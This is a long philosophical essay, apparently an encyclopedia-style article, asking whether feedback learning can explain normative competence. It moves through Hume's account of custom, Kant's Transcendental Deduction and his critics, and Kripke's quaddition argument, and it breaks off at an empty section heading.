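# Can learning from feedback explain normative competence, or does it need an a priori structure?

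## Hume's causal account of reasoning and the question it leaves open

Normative competence is the ability to recognise what a standard requires and to act or judge because the standard requires it. A child who corrects her own "mouses" to "mice" exercises it, and so does a juror who sets a rumour aside because rumour is not evidence. Few people would credit a parrot that says "mice" on cue with the same ability. Philosophers disagree about where the ability comes from. Some think creatures come to grasp right and wrong ways of doing things after acting and being rewarded or hurt by the results enough times. Others think no amount of such learning could produce this ability unless the learner, or the activity of judging, already had a structure that does not come from experience. The dispute covers reasoning, language and morals, and it has recently extended to engineering because engineers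 now train machines by trial and reward.

The question took its modern shape in the eighteenth century. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) and *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) tried to explain how people reason about the world by finding the causes of their reasoning. Immanuel Kant replied that causes explain why people judge as they do, but not what makes a judgement right. Whether that reply is fair depends a good deal on what Hume's explanation was.

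### From past bread to the next loaf

Suppose a woman has eaten bread every day for years and it has always nourished her. She expects a fresh loaf to nourish her too.

Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, first argues that she cannot get that expectation by inspecting the loaf. Her senses give her its colour, weight and consistency, but these qualities do not reveal what makes bread nourishing. Adam, on his first day and with perfect powers of reason, could not have worked out from the clearness of water that it would suffocate him. So the expectation must depend on experience. But experience, strictly taken, covers only the loaves she has already eaten. Hume asks what argument leads from the proposition that those loaves nourished her to the separate proposition that this one will.

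Hume recognises two kinds of argument, and neither can prove that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. A demonstration, as in geometry, proves a claim by showing that its denial is a contradiction, but there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks like all the others and fails to nourish. All reasoning about matters of fact rests on experience and already assumes the resemblance, so using it to prove that assumption is circular. Adding that the future has resembled the past so far does not help, because that is one more fact about the past.

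Hume gives two further reasons for thinking that no argument is involved. The first is that assurance grows with repetition. One loaf would have given the woman little assurance and a thousand give her plenty, although the thousandth was just like the first. Conclusions of reason do not gain strength in this way, since what a geometer learns from one circle holds at once for every circle. The second is that infants and animals learn from experience as adults do. A child who has burnt his hand at a candle keeps it away from the next one, and anyone who claims that he reasoned his way to this must give an argument simple enough for an infant.

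In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume says that custom moves the mind, meaning a propensity that comes from repetition without any help from reasoning. The woman has so often been nourished by what looks and tastes like bread that the sight of a loaf makes her think at once of being fed, without having to remember any particular breakfast. In the *Treatise*, Hume describes a traveller who stops at the edge of a river because he thinks of sinking as soon as he sees the water, before he has time to reflect or go through the drownings he has heard of.

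This explains why the idea of nourishment comes to her, but not why she believes it. She could imagine the loaf feeding her while knowing it to be a plaster model. Hume argues that belief cannot be an extra idea added to the first, because people can combine ideas as they please and could then believe whatever they liked. Two people may read the same book, one as fiction and the other as history, and have the same ideas in the same order. They differ in how they hold those ideas, which are firmer and livelier to the believer and have more influence on what he feels and does. This liveliness comes from something present to the senses or memory, here the loaf in view, and passes to the idea of nourishment through the link that custom has made. The *Treatise* therefore defines belief as a "lively idea related to or associated with a present impression". Hume was never quite happy with "lively"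 and admitted that he could find no term that fully fitted the feeling.

Hume's mechanism needs only repeated conjunction, the habit that repetition creates, and a present loaf to trigger the habit. It produces a lively expectation. Hume thinks people are lucky to have this mechanism, because reason is slow, makes mistakes and hardly appears in the first years of life, while people need to anticipate events from the start.

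### Why she expects it, and whether she should

Custom explains why the woman infers that the loaf will feed her. Whether the inference is a good one is a separate question. In one sentence of the *Enquiry*, Hume allows that the conclusion about new loaves "may justly be inferred" from the old ones, which is a claim about correctness, and adds that people in fact always do infer it, which is what the theory of custom explains.

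A loaf made with rye that carries ergot, a poisonous fungus, can look much like any other. When the woman sees such a loaf, her history and habit are the same as before and the idea of nourishment comes to her as vividly as ever, but her belief that the loaf will nourish her is false. One might still say that she reasoned well and was unlucky. Her neighbour, who refuses all bread because he once had a nightmare after eating some, is right about this loaf but reasoned badly. So at least two standards apply, truth for the belief and support by the evidence for the inference, and a person can meet either without the other.

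In Hume's account, more cases make a stronger habit, so a thousand good breakfasts should outweigh one nightmare, and strength of belief roughly follows strength of evidence. Hume himself gives exceptions. A drunkard who has just watched a companion die of drink dreads the same end, but he feels safe again as the memory fades, though the evidence has not changed. Hume says that such beliefs come from the same principles as the respectable ones, and that philosophers merely decline to count them as reasonable. If one mechanism produces both the beliefs that people should hold and the beliefs that they should not, then knowing that a belief came from that mechanism does not settle whether people should hold it.

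In his boldest passage, Hume seems to deny that there is anything more to settle. He writes that all probable reasoning is "nothing but a species of sensation", and that to prefer one argument to another is only to feel that it has more influence. Taken alone, this would imply that an argument can't feel stronger and yet be worse, but Hume allows for such arguments a few sections later.

### Habits that correct habits

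The plaster loaf in the shop window has the colour and shape of bread, so a hungry passer-by will think of eating before she thinks of plaster. Hume attributes such errors to circumstances that usually accompany a cause but contribute nothing to its effect. If these circumstances are striking and frequent enough, they make us think of the effect even when the real cause is absent. His example is a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage. The man knows that the iron will hold him, but he trembles anyway because he has so often experienced height and falling together. Hume explains prejudice in the same way. People who have formed the rule that an Irishman cannot have wit will keep to it even when they are talking with a witty one.

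Against rash generalisations like these Hume sets other general rules, by which people "ought to regulate" their judgements of cause and effect. The mind looks back at what it has just done, compares it with its more general and settled ways of reasoning, finds it irregular and rejects it. Hume, in *Rules by which to judge of causes and effects*, sets out eight such rules; Mattey, in *Notes on Hume's Treatise*, identifies them, with some caution, as the reflective rules that Hume had in mind when he contrasted the wise with the vulgar. In short form they are:

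1. Cause and effect are next to each other in space and time.
2. The cause comes before the effect.
3. The two are constantly joined.
4. The same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect never comes from any other cause.
5. Where different objects have the same effect, the cause is some quality they share.
6. Where similar objects have different effects, the cause lies in the point on which they differ.
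7. Where an effect grows and shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause produces a part of the effect (with a warning against hasty use, since more warmth is pleasant only up to a point).
8. An object that exists for a time in its full perfection without producing the effect is not the effect's sole cause.

Suppose the woman now eats from two similar loaves and falls ill after one of them. Custom alone might lead her to avoid all bread, or to disregard the bad loaf because she has eaten a thousand good ones. By the sixth rule, she should look for a difference between the two loaves, and she finds that the baker made the bad one from a new sack of rye. If a neighbour who made porridge from the same sack is also ill, the fifth rule suggests that the cause is the grain, which the loaf and the porridge have in common. She can then refuse a loaf made from that rye, even if it looks perfect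 and she has eaten such loaves all her life.

She may even learn this from one careful trial. A single case cannot form a habit, so Hume appeals to a more general one. She has had millions of experiences in which like objects in like circumstances produced like effects, and Hume thinks the general expectation they created makes the single case convincing. The fourth rule states the same principle, and Hume says that it comes from experience. He suspects that the natural principles of the understanding might have supplied all the rules even if he had not written them down. He adds that the rules are easy to invent and extremely hard to apply.

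Hume can explain how a creature with only habits, and no special faculty, can find fault with one habit in light of others and end up believing something contrary to its first impulse. This is a real achievement, and critics who treat him as a theorist of blind association tend to overlook it.

Hume's account does not explain why the correcting habit should have authority over the habit it corrects. He calls the first more extensive and constant and the second capricious, but these are differences a psychologist could measure. It is a further claim that the more extensive and constant habit deserves to prevail. Hume says that either may prevail, depending on a person's character, and he calls people wise when reflection prevails in them. "Wise" may only mean having very general habits. If it is a term of praise, the causal account has not yet justified it. The reflective rules do have a better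 record, but relying on them tomorrow because of that record repeats the inference from old loaves to new ones. This is no reason to doubt the eight rules, but Hume relies on their being right without explaining why they are.

Some interpreters would object to separating causes from correctness in this way. Smith, in *Hume on Belief and Vindicatory Explanations*, argues that for Hume an explanation of how someone came to a belief can itself show that she is entitled to it. Tracing the woman's expectation to her long experience with bread partly defends it, whereas other beliefs lose their warrant once their origin is known. People often do answer "How do you know?" by describing how they came to believe something, which supports his view. But Smith does not treat experience as the play of mindless forces. He holds that the understanding a person builds up over time shapes what she can perceive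 and think, and that the setting in which beliefs form is irreducibly normative. If he is right, Hume has a theory of justified belief, but it does not explain correctness by causes such as repetition and liveliness alone. Smith contrasts his reading with others that appeal only to natural properties, such as a tendency to produce true beliefs, an idea that has a long history of its own.

### Who understands the ideas?

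A related but deeper difficulty is how the woman can have a belief about bread at all. Hume explains belief using ideas, which are fainter copies of sensations. An idea of nourishment comes to her mind, and it is livelier than something she merely imagines. But it is unclear why having that idea amounts to taking *this loaf* to be *nourishing*, since a picture of a loaf can lie in a drawer without any judgment being made about the loaf.

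One answer is that she, or something in her, looks at the idea and understands it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the resulting difficulty "Hume's problem". Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, quotes Dennett's premise that "something is a representation only for or to someone". If ideas represent only to a user who understands them, then a theory that uses ideas to explain understanding already presupposes it. The inner user is a homunculus, a little man in the head, whose ability to read ideas also needs explaining. Either he has his own ideas and a smaller homunculus to read them, and so on without end, or his understanding is left unexplained. Balderas Rosas notes that Descartes had already warned his readers not to imagine a second pair of eyes inside the brain looking at the images on the retina.

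Hume posits no such reader. His ideas call one another up by association, and custom does the rest. This avoids the regress, at the price of leaving it unclear what makes the ideas *about* anything. Kirkby (2013), in *On Judgement*, who admires Hume's project as a forerunner of cognitive science, concludes that Hume never deals adequately with this aboutness, which philosophers call intentionality, and that Kant's theory of judgement sets out from the same problem. (Dennett's own way out, which divides the reader into ever stupider parts, belongs to the attempts to build understanding from below.)

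Both difficulties concern how a belief can be mistaken. The belief that the loaf is nourishing is mistaken if the loaf is poisonous, but no degree of liveliness makes an idea mistaken.

### The terms of the dispute

A *norm* is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, permitted or forbidden. Hume's sixth rule is a norm of reasoning, and the rule that bakers must not sell short weight is a norm of trade. A *correctness condition* is what must be true for a particular judgement, word or action to be right. The correctness condition for the judgement that this loaf will nourish is that the loaf will nourish.

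*Conforming* to a rule is behaving in accordance with it, for whatever reason. *Following* a rule is behaving in accordance with it because one takes the rule to require that behaviour. A dog that has twice been sick after eating mouldy crusts and now avoids them conforms to the rule against eating mouldy bread. A cook who throws the crusts away because she accepts that rule follows it. The dog has a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions, and Hume's habits are also dispositions. Dispositions are clearly sufficient for conforming to a rule. The hard question is whether enough of them, correcting one another as Hume describes, would ever amount to following one.

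The dog learned from *feedback*, a signal that results from an action and changes how the learner acts later. Hume's custom is broader, since it can also form when the learner only watches events occur together.

To *naturalise* something is to explain it wholly in terms the sciences use, such as causes, selection and learning. Naturalising norms can mean either of two projects. The first is to explain causally how people come to judge by norms and care about them, which Kant's followers can fully accept. The second is to give a reduction, a theory on which being correct *is* some natural fact, for example that a good inference is one produced by a habit that reliably leads to truth. A successful causal explanation is not by itself a reduction, and much of the quarrel over Hume comes from reading his explanation as one.

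*A priori structure*, meaning structure not derived from experience, is even more ambiguous. It can mean structure built into the learner before learning begins. Hume accepts a priori structure in this sense, since he describes the tendency to expect like effects from like causes as an instinct implanted by nature. It can also mean whatever a creature must have for anything it does to count as judging. For example, a mind without the concept of a cause could perhaps link bread with nourishment and still not judge that bread nourishes. Or it can mean what a person can know to be true without consulting experience, and Hume denies that his fourth rule can be known this way. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, because an inborn expectation may be false, and every infant might have to learn a capacity that all judging requires.

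*Normative competence* has two uses. In the philosophy of responsibility, it means a capacity to respond to reasons. Susan Wolf ties responsibility to the ability to see what there is good reason to do and to act accordingly, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish recognising reasons from acting on them. The definition at the head of this section is of this kind. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield uses the phrase more narrowly, for the ability to detect social *sanctions* (responses that penalise behaviour others count as wrong), attribute them to particular behaviours, and adjust one's later actions. An entirely self-interested agent can have this ability, which suits Hadfield's aim of explaining how a stable order can arise among agents of any kind.

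Suppose a baker starts giving full weight after noticing that customers leave bakers who cheat. He is competent in Hadfield's sense, whether or not he sees anything wrong with cheating. If the town also shuns bakers who sell to foreigners, he will learn equally well to turn foreigners away. But someone competent in the philosophers' sense could recognise the shunning and still ask whether there is any reason to turn a foreigner away.

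## Kant's answer: rules that experience cannot supply

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) thought that Hume's account of custom could be right as psychology and still leave the main question open. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), he argues that the woman who judges that a loaf will nourish her must use certain concepts, including the concept of a cause, which she could not have learned from any number of loaves. He also argues that she has a right to use them. He states the case more briefly in the *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics* (1783).

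### The question of fact and the question of right

In the central chapter of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant asks for a "deduction", in the legal sense, of some of the concepts people think with. Jurists, as he describes them, distinguish the question of fact from the question of right, and call the proof of a right a deduction. Suppose a farmer's neighbour disputes his claim to a field. A court will want to know how the farmer came to be there, which he can explain by saying that his father ploughed the field and he carried on. This is the question of fact. The court will also want to know whether he holds the title, which is the question of right.

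Most concepts do not need a special argument to justify their use. If somebody doubts that "bread" applies to anything, we can show them a loaf. Nearly everyone also uses the words "fate" and "fortune", but nobody can cite anything in experience or reason that gives them a right to. Kant worries that "cause" may be in the same position.

To call A the cause of B is to claim that B follows from A necessarily, by a rule without exceptions. From experience, people can learn that B usually follows A, or has always done so thus far. Further cases can extend that generalization but can't show that B must follow. Hume had already noticed this, and concluded that the necessity is only a feeling that custom produces and people mistake for a feature of things. Kant thinks that either the concept of a cause has its source in the understanding itself, or people should give it up as a "phantom of the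 brain".

John Locke had tried to trace how people get from particular perceptions to general concepts, and Kant calls that kind of inquiry a great service. But it answers only the question of fact. It cannot give anyone a right to the concept of a cause, because people use this concept to claim more than any experience in its history contained. Kant also has a shorter argument against Locke and Hume. People have a mathematics and a general science of nature that hold necessarily, he argues, so their basic concepts can't come from experience. Hume would deny that natural science has this necessity, so Kant's case against him depends on the longer argument.

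### Concepts as rules

Kant treats concepts as rules rather than as copies of sensations, which is what Hume took ideas to be. Kant points out that no image could match the concept of a triangle, because any image will be right-angled, obtuse or acute, while the concept covers all three. For him, the concept is a rule for combining three straight lines. Similarly, the concept of a dog is a rule by which someone can imagine a four-footed animal of a certain general shape without having any particular dog in mind.

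A concept also limits what else one may think. Someone who takes the dark shape across a path to be a body must take it to be extended and impenetrable. If it is only the shadow of a branch, her foot goes through it, and she finds that she applied the concept wrongly. People can misapply a rule, a possibility of error that was missing from Hume's lively ideas.

Kant defines the understanding in several ways, such as a power of thought or of judgement, but he prefers to call it the "faculty of rules". A person can use a rule while barely aware of it. When the woman counts her loaves, she has to take each number as the result of adding one to the number before. If she forgot this, she would never know that she was reaching a total.

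People get most of their concepts, such as those of dogs and bread, from experience. Kant claims that twelve very general concepts, which he calls categories, do not come from experience. He derives them from the forms that judgements can take. For instance, a judgement of the form "if A, then B" relates a ground to its consequence, and the concept of a cause applies that relation to events in time.

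### The sun and the stone

In the *Prolegomena*, Kant contrasts two statements about a stone in sunlight. "When the sun shines on the stone, it grows warm" reports only that two perceptions have occurred together, no matter how many people have had them or how often. "The sun warms the stone" states that the warmth follows from the sunshine by a rule, so it is meant to hold for everyone, including people who have never seen the stone. Kant calls the first a judgement of perception and the second a judgement of experience.

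The report that two perceptions occur together and the claim that the sun warms the stone have different correctness conditions. Suppose a servant lights a stove under the stone every sunny morning, before the sun is strong enough to warm it. The report is still true, but the claim about the sun is false. Hume's rules for comparing similar cases would help an observer find the stove, and Kant does not object to them. He asks what she is claiming before she finds it, when she has never had one perception without the other.

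Kant makes the same contrast in the *Critique* with a heavy body. If association were all I had, I could say that I feel a weight whenever I lift the body, but I could not say that the body *is* heavy. To say that it is heavy is to claim that the body and its weight belong together in the object, whatever my own state may be. Kant calls this judgement empirical and contingent, so he is not claiming that bodies are necessarily heavy. The necessity lies in the claim that anyone who judges about this body ought to judge the same.

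In the stone example, even the supposedly bare report mentions a sun and a stone, which are lasting objects with changing properties. By Kant's own account, thinking of such objects requires categories. The two sentences are therefore best read as showing what one category, cause, adds to judgements that already contain other categories.

### The house and the ship

In the Second Analogy of the *Critique*, Kant argues that every event has a cause. He compares looking at a house with watching a ship drift downstream. A person looking at the house sees the roof, then the windows, then the door. Watching the ship, she sees it first beside a mill, say, and then beside a bridge lower down. Her perceptions follow one another in both cases, but she thinks the ship was at the mill before it was at the bridge without thinking that the roof existed before the door.

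No single perception marks this difference, and she cannot look at time itself to see when each thing happened. Kant answers that she could have looked at the house from the bottom up, but could not have seen the ship at the bridge first. She treats the order of her perceptions of the ship as fixed by what was happening. Kant argues that to do this, she must suppose that the change followed by a rule from something before it. (The cause might be the current together with the lack of wind. It is not the ship's earlier position at the mill.) She therefore needs the concept of a cause to perceive an event rather than just have a series of perceptions.

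P. F. Strawson objected in *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) that Kant confuses two necessities. If the ship drifted from the mill to the bridge and she saw it throughout, her perceptions had to come in that order. But this does not mean that the ship had to drift. A ship that moved for no reason would have produced the same perceptions in the same order.

This objection is serious if Kant is describing what fixes the order, but it has less force if he is asking what entitles the observer to say that the ship moved. Stern (2022), in *Explaining Synthetic a priori Knowledge*, defends the second reading and cites Kant's statement that a mere sequence of perceptions, without a rule, does not *justify* anyone in asserting a sequence in the object. Stern also quotes Paul Guyer, who takes Kant to be stating a condition for justifying judgements about objects, not for having images or beliefs.

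Hutton (2019) goes further in *Normativity and Representation in Kant's Theory of Cognition*, arguing that the "necessary" order of perceptions is an order the observer *ought* to adopt. Given what she already accepts about currents and ships, she would be irrational not to judge that the ship was at the mill first. He extends this obligation below the level of explicit belief, to how her imagination arranges what she perceives. Similar readings have been influential, and philosophers including Robert Brandom have built their own theories on them.

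A norm must be something one can break, as Clinton Tolley has argued against some readings of Kant's logic. Hutton's obligation meets this condition. A wishful observer, waiting for a ship to come *up* the river, can accept everything the first observer accepts, have the same perceptions, and still judge, badly, that the ship is approaching. If Kant is right, someone without any concept of a cause would not be making this mistake, because she would not yet be judging that anything had happened.

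### The Transcendental Deduction

Both examples assume that people make judgments about objects. A follower of Hume could reply that people only seem to do this, and really just have one lively idea after another. Kant tries to rule this out in the Transcendental Deduction ("transcendental" is his word for an inquiry into what makes experience possible). His argument in the 1787 version is roughly as follows.

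1. The senses supply many separate impressions but never the connections between them. The person who has the impressions must connect them.
2. Each of my impressions must be one to which I could add "I think". If I could not, it would be nothing to me.
3. The same "I" must be able to accompany all of them, so I must be able to combine them in a single consciousness. Otherwise I would have, in Kant's words, "as many-coloured and diverse a self" as I have impressions.
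4. An object is whatever unites a range of impressions under a concept, as the concept of a house unites roof, windows and door. Since uniting impressions requires a single consciousness, that unity is also what relates them to an object.
5. The act of uniting impressions in this way is judgement. Association links them too, but only for the individual, in the way that a word reminds one man of one thing and another man of something else.
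6. Judgement has certain basic forms, and the categories are these forms applied to what the senses supply. So whatever I am aware of as a single object falls under the categories.
7. Human beings perceive everything in space or time, and to perceive a stretch of space or time as one thing already takes an act of combination. So perception itself falls under the categories. When I see water freeze, for example, I put a liquid state and a solid state in a definite order, and this takes the concept of a cause.
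8. The categories therefore hold for everything that human beings can experience. They give no knowledge of things as they may be in themselves, apart from how they appear to us.

Kant calls the principle behind the second and third steps analytic, meaning that it only spells out what it is for impressions to be *mine*. Little seems wrong with it, but the fourth and fifth steps are more doubtful. Perhaps a mind could hold its impressions together by memory and habit without taking any of them to be of an object, much as people do in a fever. Kant replies that impressions which could not be connected by rules would amount to less than a dream and would belong to nobody's experience. That is plausible if the impressions are completely chaotic, but it is less clear that a mind needs full judgements, including the concept of a cause, to have any unity at all.

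Kant's view of animals makes this harder to decide. On Hutton's reading, Kant allows that animals can represent objects even though their mental life is purely associative. If so, the Deduction must be an argument that rules are needed for judging, the kind of awareness in which one takes something to be so, and not for every kind of awareness of objects.

Kant admits a gap in the sixth step, which is that nobody can explain why we have these forms of judgement and no others. A critic may therefore reject his list of twelve and still accept that judging needs some rules that association could not supply, which is the point in dispute with Hume.

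In the 1781 edition, Kant also uses Hume's own account of habit against him. If cinnabar, a heavy red ore, were sometimes red and sometimes black, sometimes heavy and sometimes light, nobody's imagination would have had occasion to link its colour with its weight. So habits can form only in a world that is already regular, and Kant asks what that regularity rests on. Hume could accept that habits need a regular world but reject the question, and say that the world has been regular so far and we have been lucky. Kant thinks luck is not enough, because perceptions that only happened to be connectable might just as well not have been, and then they would not have belonged to one consciousness. But this reply repeats the third step of the Deduction, so the cinnabar example illustrates the argument without giving it independent support.

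The conclusion is also modest. Kant says that people must learn all particular laws, such as that the sun warms stones or that bread nourishes, from experience. He agrees with Hume that the woman has to eat bread to find out what it does. But he thinks she could not learn from experience to take her breakfasts as evidence of how things are.

### Why an inborn concept of cause would not be enough

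At the end of the Deduction, Kant considers a theological version of Hume's implanted instinct. In this version, the Creator gave us a disposition to think in terms of causes from the first moment of our existence, and arranged nature to agree with it. The categories would then come neither from experience nor from the conditions of experience. What Kant says next would apply equally if natural selection had taken the Creator's place.

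Kant has two objections. The first is that once we allow implanted dispositions, there is no limit to how many we may assume. The second, which he calls decisive, is that the categories would lose their necessity. If I connect rye with illness only because of how I am made, I cannot say that the two are connected, only that I am unable to think of them otherwise. This, he writes, "is exactly what the sceptic most desires". It would also make argument impossible. If the neighbour has a different constitution and cannot help connecting the illness with the new moon, we can each report a compulsion, but neither of us has said anything the other must accept or refute.

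Someone who thinks that a belief is justified if a reliable mechanism produced it will find Kant's argument too quick. The implanted disposition was supposed to be in harmony with nature, so the expectations it produced would be mostly true. Kant can grant that such expectations would be useful and even dependable. But he holds that "the rye *made* me ill" means more than "I expect illness after rye, and my expectations are dependable", and that a mechanism that produces dependable expectations does not entitle anyone to the causal claim. How strong one finds this reply will depend on whether one thinks causal claims do mean more.

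In this passage, Kant argues that being built in before learning, one of the three senses of a priori structure, is not enough, although readers often take him to believe in inborn ideas. He compares the view he rejects to preformation, the biological theory that an organism lies ready-made in its seed, and his own view to epigenesis, on which the organism takes shape as it develops. He claims that the categories are required for judging, and that this lets us know some truths without consulting experience. Proof that babies expect causes from birth, or that they acquire the expectation in their first year, would therefore not settle whether he is right.

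### What rules cannot teach

In *The Analytic of Principles*, the part of the *Critique* that follows the Deduction, Kant distinguishes knowing a rule from recognising a case of it. He calls the second ability judgement (in a narrower sense than before) and argues that we cannot acquire it by learning rules. Suppose a teacher gave a medical student a rule for deciding when the rule for diagnosing measles applies. The student would need judgement to apply the new rule too, and a third rule would not remove that need.

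Kant concludes that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. A physician may know pathology well enough to lecture on it and still fail to see what is wrong with a patient, either because he lacks the talent or because he has had too little training with examples and real cases. In a note, Kant adds that lack of judgement is what people ordinarily call stupidity, and that it has no remedy. Examples sharpen judgement, and he compares them to the wheeled frame in which small children learn to walk. But he warns that they seldom fit the rule exactly, and that people who rely on them may come to use rules as formulas without grasping the principle.

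So although Kant denies that experience could supply the basic rules of thought, he thinks the ability to use rules depends largely on practice. The student who calls a heat rash measles, hears that he is wrong and looks again is improving in the only way open to him. This gives a defender of learning only limited support, because Kant thinks practice sharpens a talent the student must already have, and because the student must take the fifty patients as examples *of measles*, cases that he can get right or wrong, before he can learn anything about measles from them.

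Kant claims that the categories are an exception because philosophy can specify in advance the kind of case to which each applies. The category of cause, for example, applies to a succession in time that is subject to a rule. But the exception seems smaller than he claims. The woman who fell ill after eating rye bread still has to decide whether this was such a succession or a coincidence, and Kant's specification will not help her decide.

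### Is it enough that we believe it?

Barry Stroud, in "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), asked how an argument about what thinking requires could reach a conclusion about the world. Suppose Kant has shown that nobody can judge without treating events as caused. A sceptic can answer that people need only *believe* that events have causes, and could go on judging even if that belief were false.

Kant's own defence is his idealism. He says that the events in question are appearances, which depend on the minds to which they appear. A condition on our experiencing an event is therefore a condition on the event itself, and the sceptic cannot object that it applies only to our experience. A serious drawback is that the laws of nature then hold only for things as they appear to us.

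A more modest defence gives up the conclusion about the world and keeps the one about judging. Kant could not have been content with this, because it sounds much like the position he had just rejected, that we are made so that we must think in a certain way. But an implanted disposition is a fact about one kind of creature, and another kind might judge without it. If the Deduction works even in its reduced form, no creature could judge without the categories, and the sceptic relies on them in stating his doubt. This may be enough to explain normative competence, since the question there is what a creature must have in order to judge at all, and Stroud's objection does not undermine Kant's answer to that.

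### How Kant knows about the mind

Kant's idealism also has trouble justifying its claims about the mind. In 1783, J. G. Hamann parodied Kant's guiding question by asking how the faculty of thinking is itself possible. Chulanon (2022), in *Kant and the Origin of the Concept of Mind*, calls this perhaps the first written demand that Kant justify his talk of mental faculties. G. E. Moore sharpened the demand in lectures of 1910–11, which Stern reconstructs. Kant says we can know without checking that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles because our minds make every triangle appear that way. Bertrand Russell compared this to wearing blue spectacles: if you never take them off, you can be sure of seeing everything blue. Moore asks how anyone knows that the spectacles will stay on. The claim that all human minds work this way, and always will, is itself a universal claim that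 goes beyond the meanings of its words, which is the kind of claim Kant set out to explain.

Stern presents the result as a dilemma. If Kant explains our knowledge of the mind by a further feature of the mind, one can ask how we know about that feature, and so on without end. If he says instead that we know the mind in another way, for instance by direct insight into what a unified self requires, he accepts a way of knowing necessary truths that does not depend on idealism. A metaphysician can then claim to know the world in the same way.

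Stern finds most of the available replies inadequate. The claim about the mind does not seem true by definition, since people can deny it without contradicting themselves. Kant might infer it as the best explanation of our a priori knowledge, but this assumes that we have such knowledge, and Hume doubted that we know, for example, that every event has a cause. Reflecting on our own thinking may show that it has a certain form, but not that it must.

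Stern's own reply returns to the idea of entitlement. Suppose a person's memory has become hopelessly unreliable. Whether she would still experience time as passing is a question about how minds work, but whether she could still *know* what happened yesterday depends on what knowledge requires. Stern argues that Kant's claims about causes are of the second kind, because they concern what justifies someone in judging that an event took place. On his view, they therefore do not rest on a theory of the mind's construction, and Moore's regress does not start. The metaphysician cannot give the same reply, because his claims about the world do not come from standards for judging.

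This seems a good answer to Moore, but it does less to support Kant's conclusion about nature. If a coin appeared on the table from nowhere, Stern's Kant would say that we should doubt our eyes first, and that we could never be justified in judging that it came from nothing. But it might still have come from nothing. Stern grants that getting from norms of judgement to claims about how the world must be is a challenge, and he leaves that task to idealism, so a reader who rejects idealism still faces Stroud's objection. The reply also starts from the standards of justification, and Kant's argument doesn't rule out that people may have arrived at those standards by generations of trial and error. Kant would say that such a history, like Locke's, answers the question of fact.

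## The modern case that causes do not settle what is correct

Kant argued that no amount of experience with rye could entitle anyone to say that rye *makes* people ill. In the twentieth century, several philosophers came to think that the same difficulty extends well beyond the concept of a cause. Everything a person has done, felt and learned to do may not settle which uses of a word are correct, even for a plain word like "plus". The best-known argument for this is in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) by the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed it from remarks by Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) without claiming that Wittgenstein would have accepted his version. The argument does not depend on Kant's claims about space, time or the twelve categories.

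### Addition and quaddition

Suppose a bookkeeper has done thousands of sums, all with numbers below 57. (The number is arbitrary. Everyone has added only finitely many numbers, so everyone has some such limit.) A customer asks her for 68 plus 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to use "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. Perhaps, he says, she has always used the word for *quaddition*, which Kripke writes as ⊕ and defines as follows:

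x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quaddition both give 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. They differ only when at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, and she has never met such a case, so her past answers fit both. The sceptic admits that his suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false, and he asks what that fact is.

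He agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and he grants that the bookkeeper's memory is perfect and her calculation sound, but he wants to know what makes her word "plus" stand for addition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two demands in his challenge. The bookkeeper must find a fact that constitutes her having meant addition, and this fact must also show why 125 is the answer she should give. She may cite any fact, including facts about her own mind.

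The example uses numbers only because their rules are so clear. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, recalls another of Kripke's examples, the word "tabair", meaning a table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower or a chair that is there. If someone has never seen furniture under the Eiffel Tower, their past use of the word "table" is consistent with it meaning either table or tabair.

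She might say that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Kripke answers that simplicity can help someone choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic is asking what fact the hypotheses are about.

### The appeal to dispositions

A better reply is that she would have said 125 if anyone had asked her for 68 plus 57. She had this disposition all along, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. According to dispositionalism, what she means by "plus" is whatever function her dispositions match. The theory fits well with an account of learning. A child's parents point at a table, say "table", praise her when she repeats it and correct her when she says it of a chair. In time she says "table" of tables she has never seen before, and on this theory her meaning *table* by the word consists in this tendency. Dispositionalism is the natural successor to Hume's theory of habit,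 and anyone who thinks that feedback explains competence has reason to hope that it works.

One of Kripke's three objections is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that the bookkeeper would die before anyone finished reading them to her, so she has no disposition to give their sum, even though the rule for addition covers them. Her dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that gives the sum for every pair of numbers she could manage and 5 for every other pair.

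People are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose she regularly answers 10 for 6 plus 5, 11 for 6 plus 6 and 12 for 6 plus 7. We want to say that she means addition and gets these sums wrong. But if she means whatever function fits her answers, then she means one that gives 10 for 6 and 5, and her answers are all correct. Dispositionalism therefore seems to count every settled error as the correct use of a symbol with a different meaning.

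Kripke thinks nearly all the difficulties come down to his remaining objection. A disposition settles what a speaker *will* say when asked for 68 plus 57. If she means addition, she *should* say 125, whether or not she will. In Kripke's words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." Kant similarly distinguished the question of fact from the question of right.

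A calculator's output does not depend on what anyone thinks about it, but the same problems arise because a calculator also has limits and can break down. If a worn part makes it display 5 for 68 plus 57, we call this a fault because its designer built it to add. A designer who wanted a quaddition machine, for which 5 is the correct answer, could sell the same device as working perfectly. Kripke concludes that the physical machine does not determine which of its outputs are faults.

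### Ideal conditions and small steps

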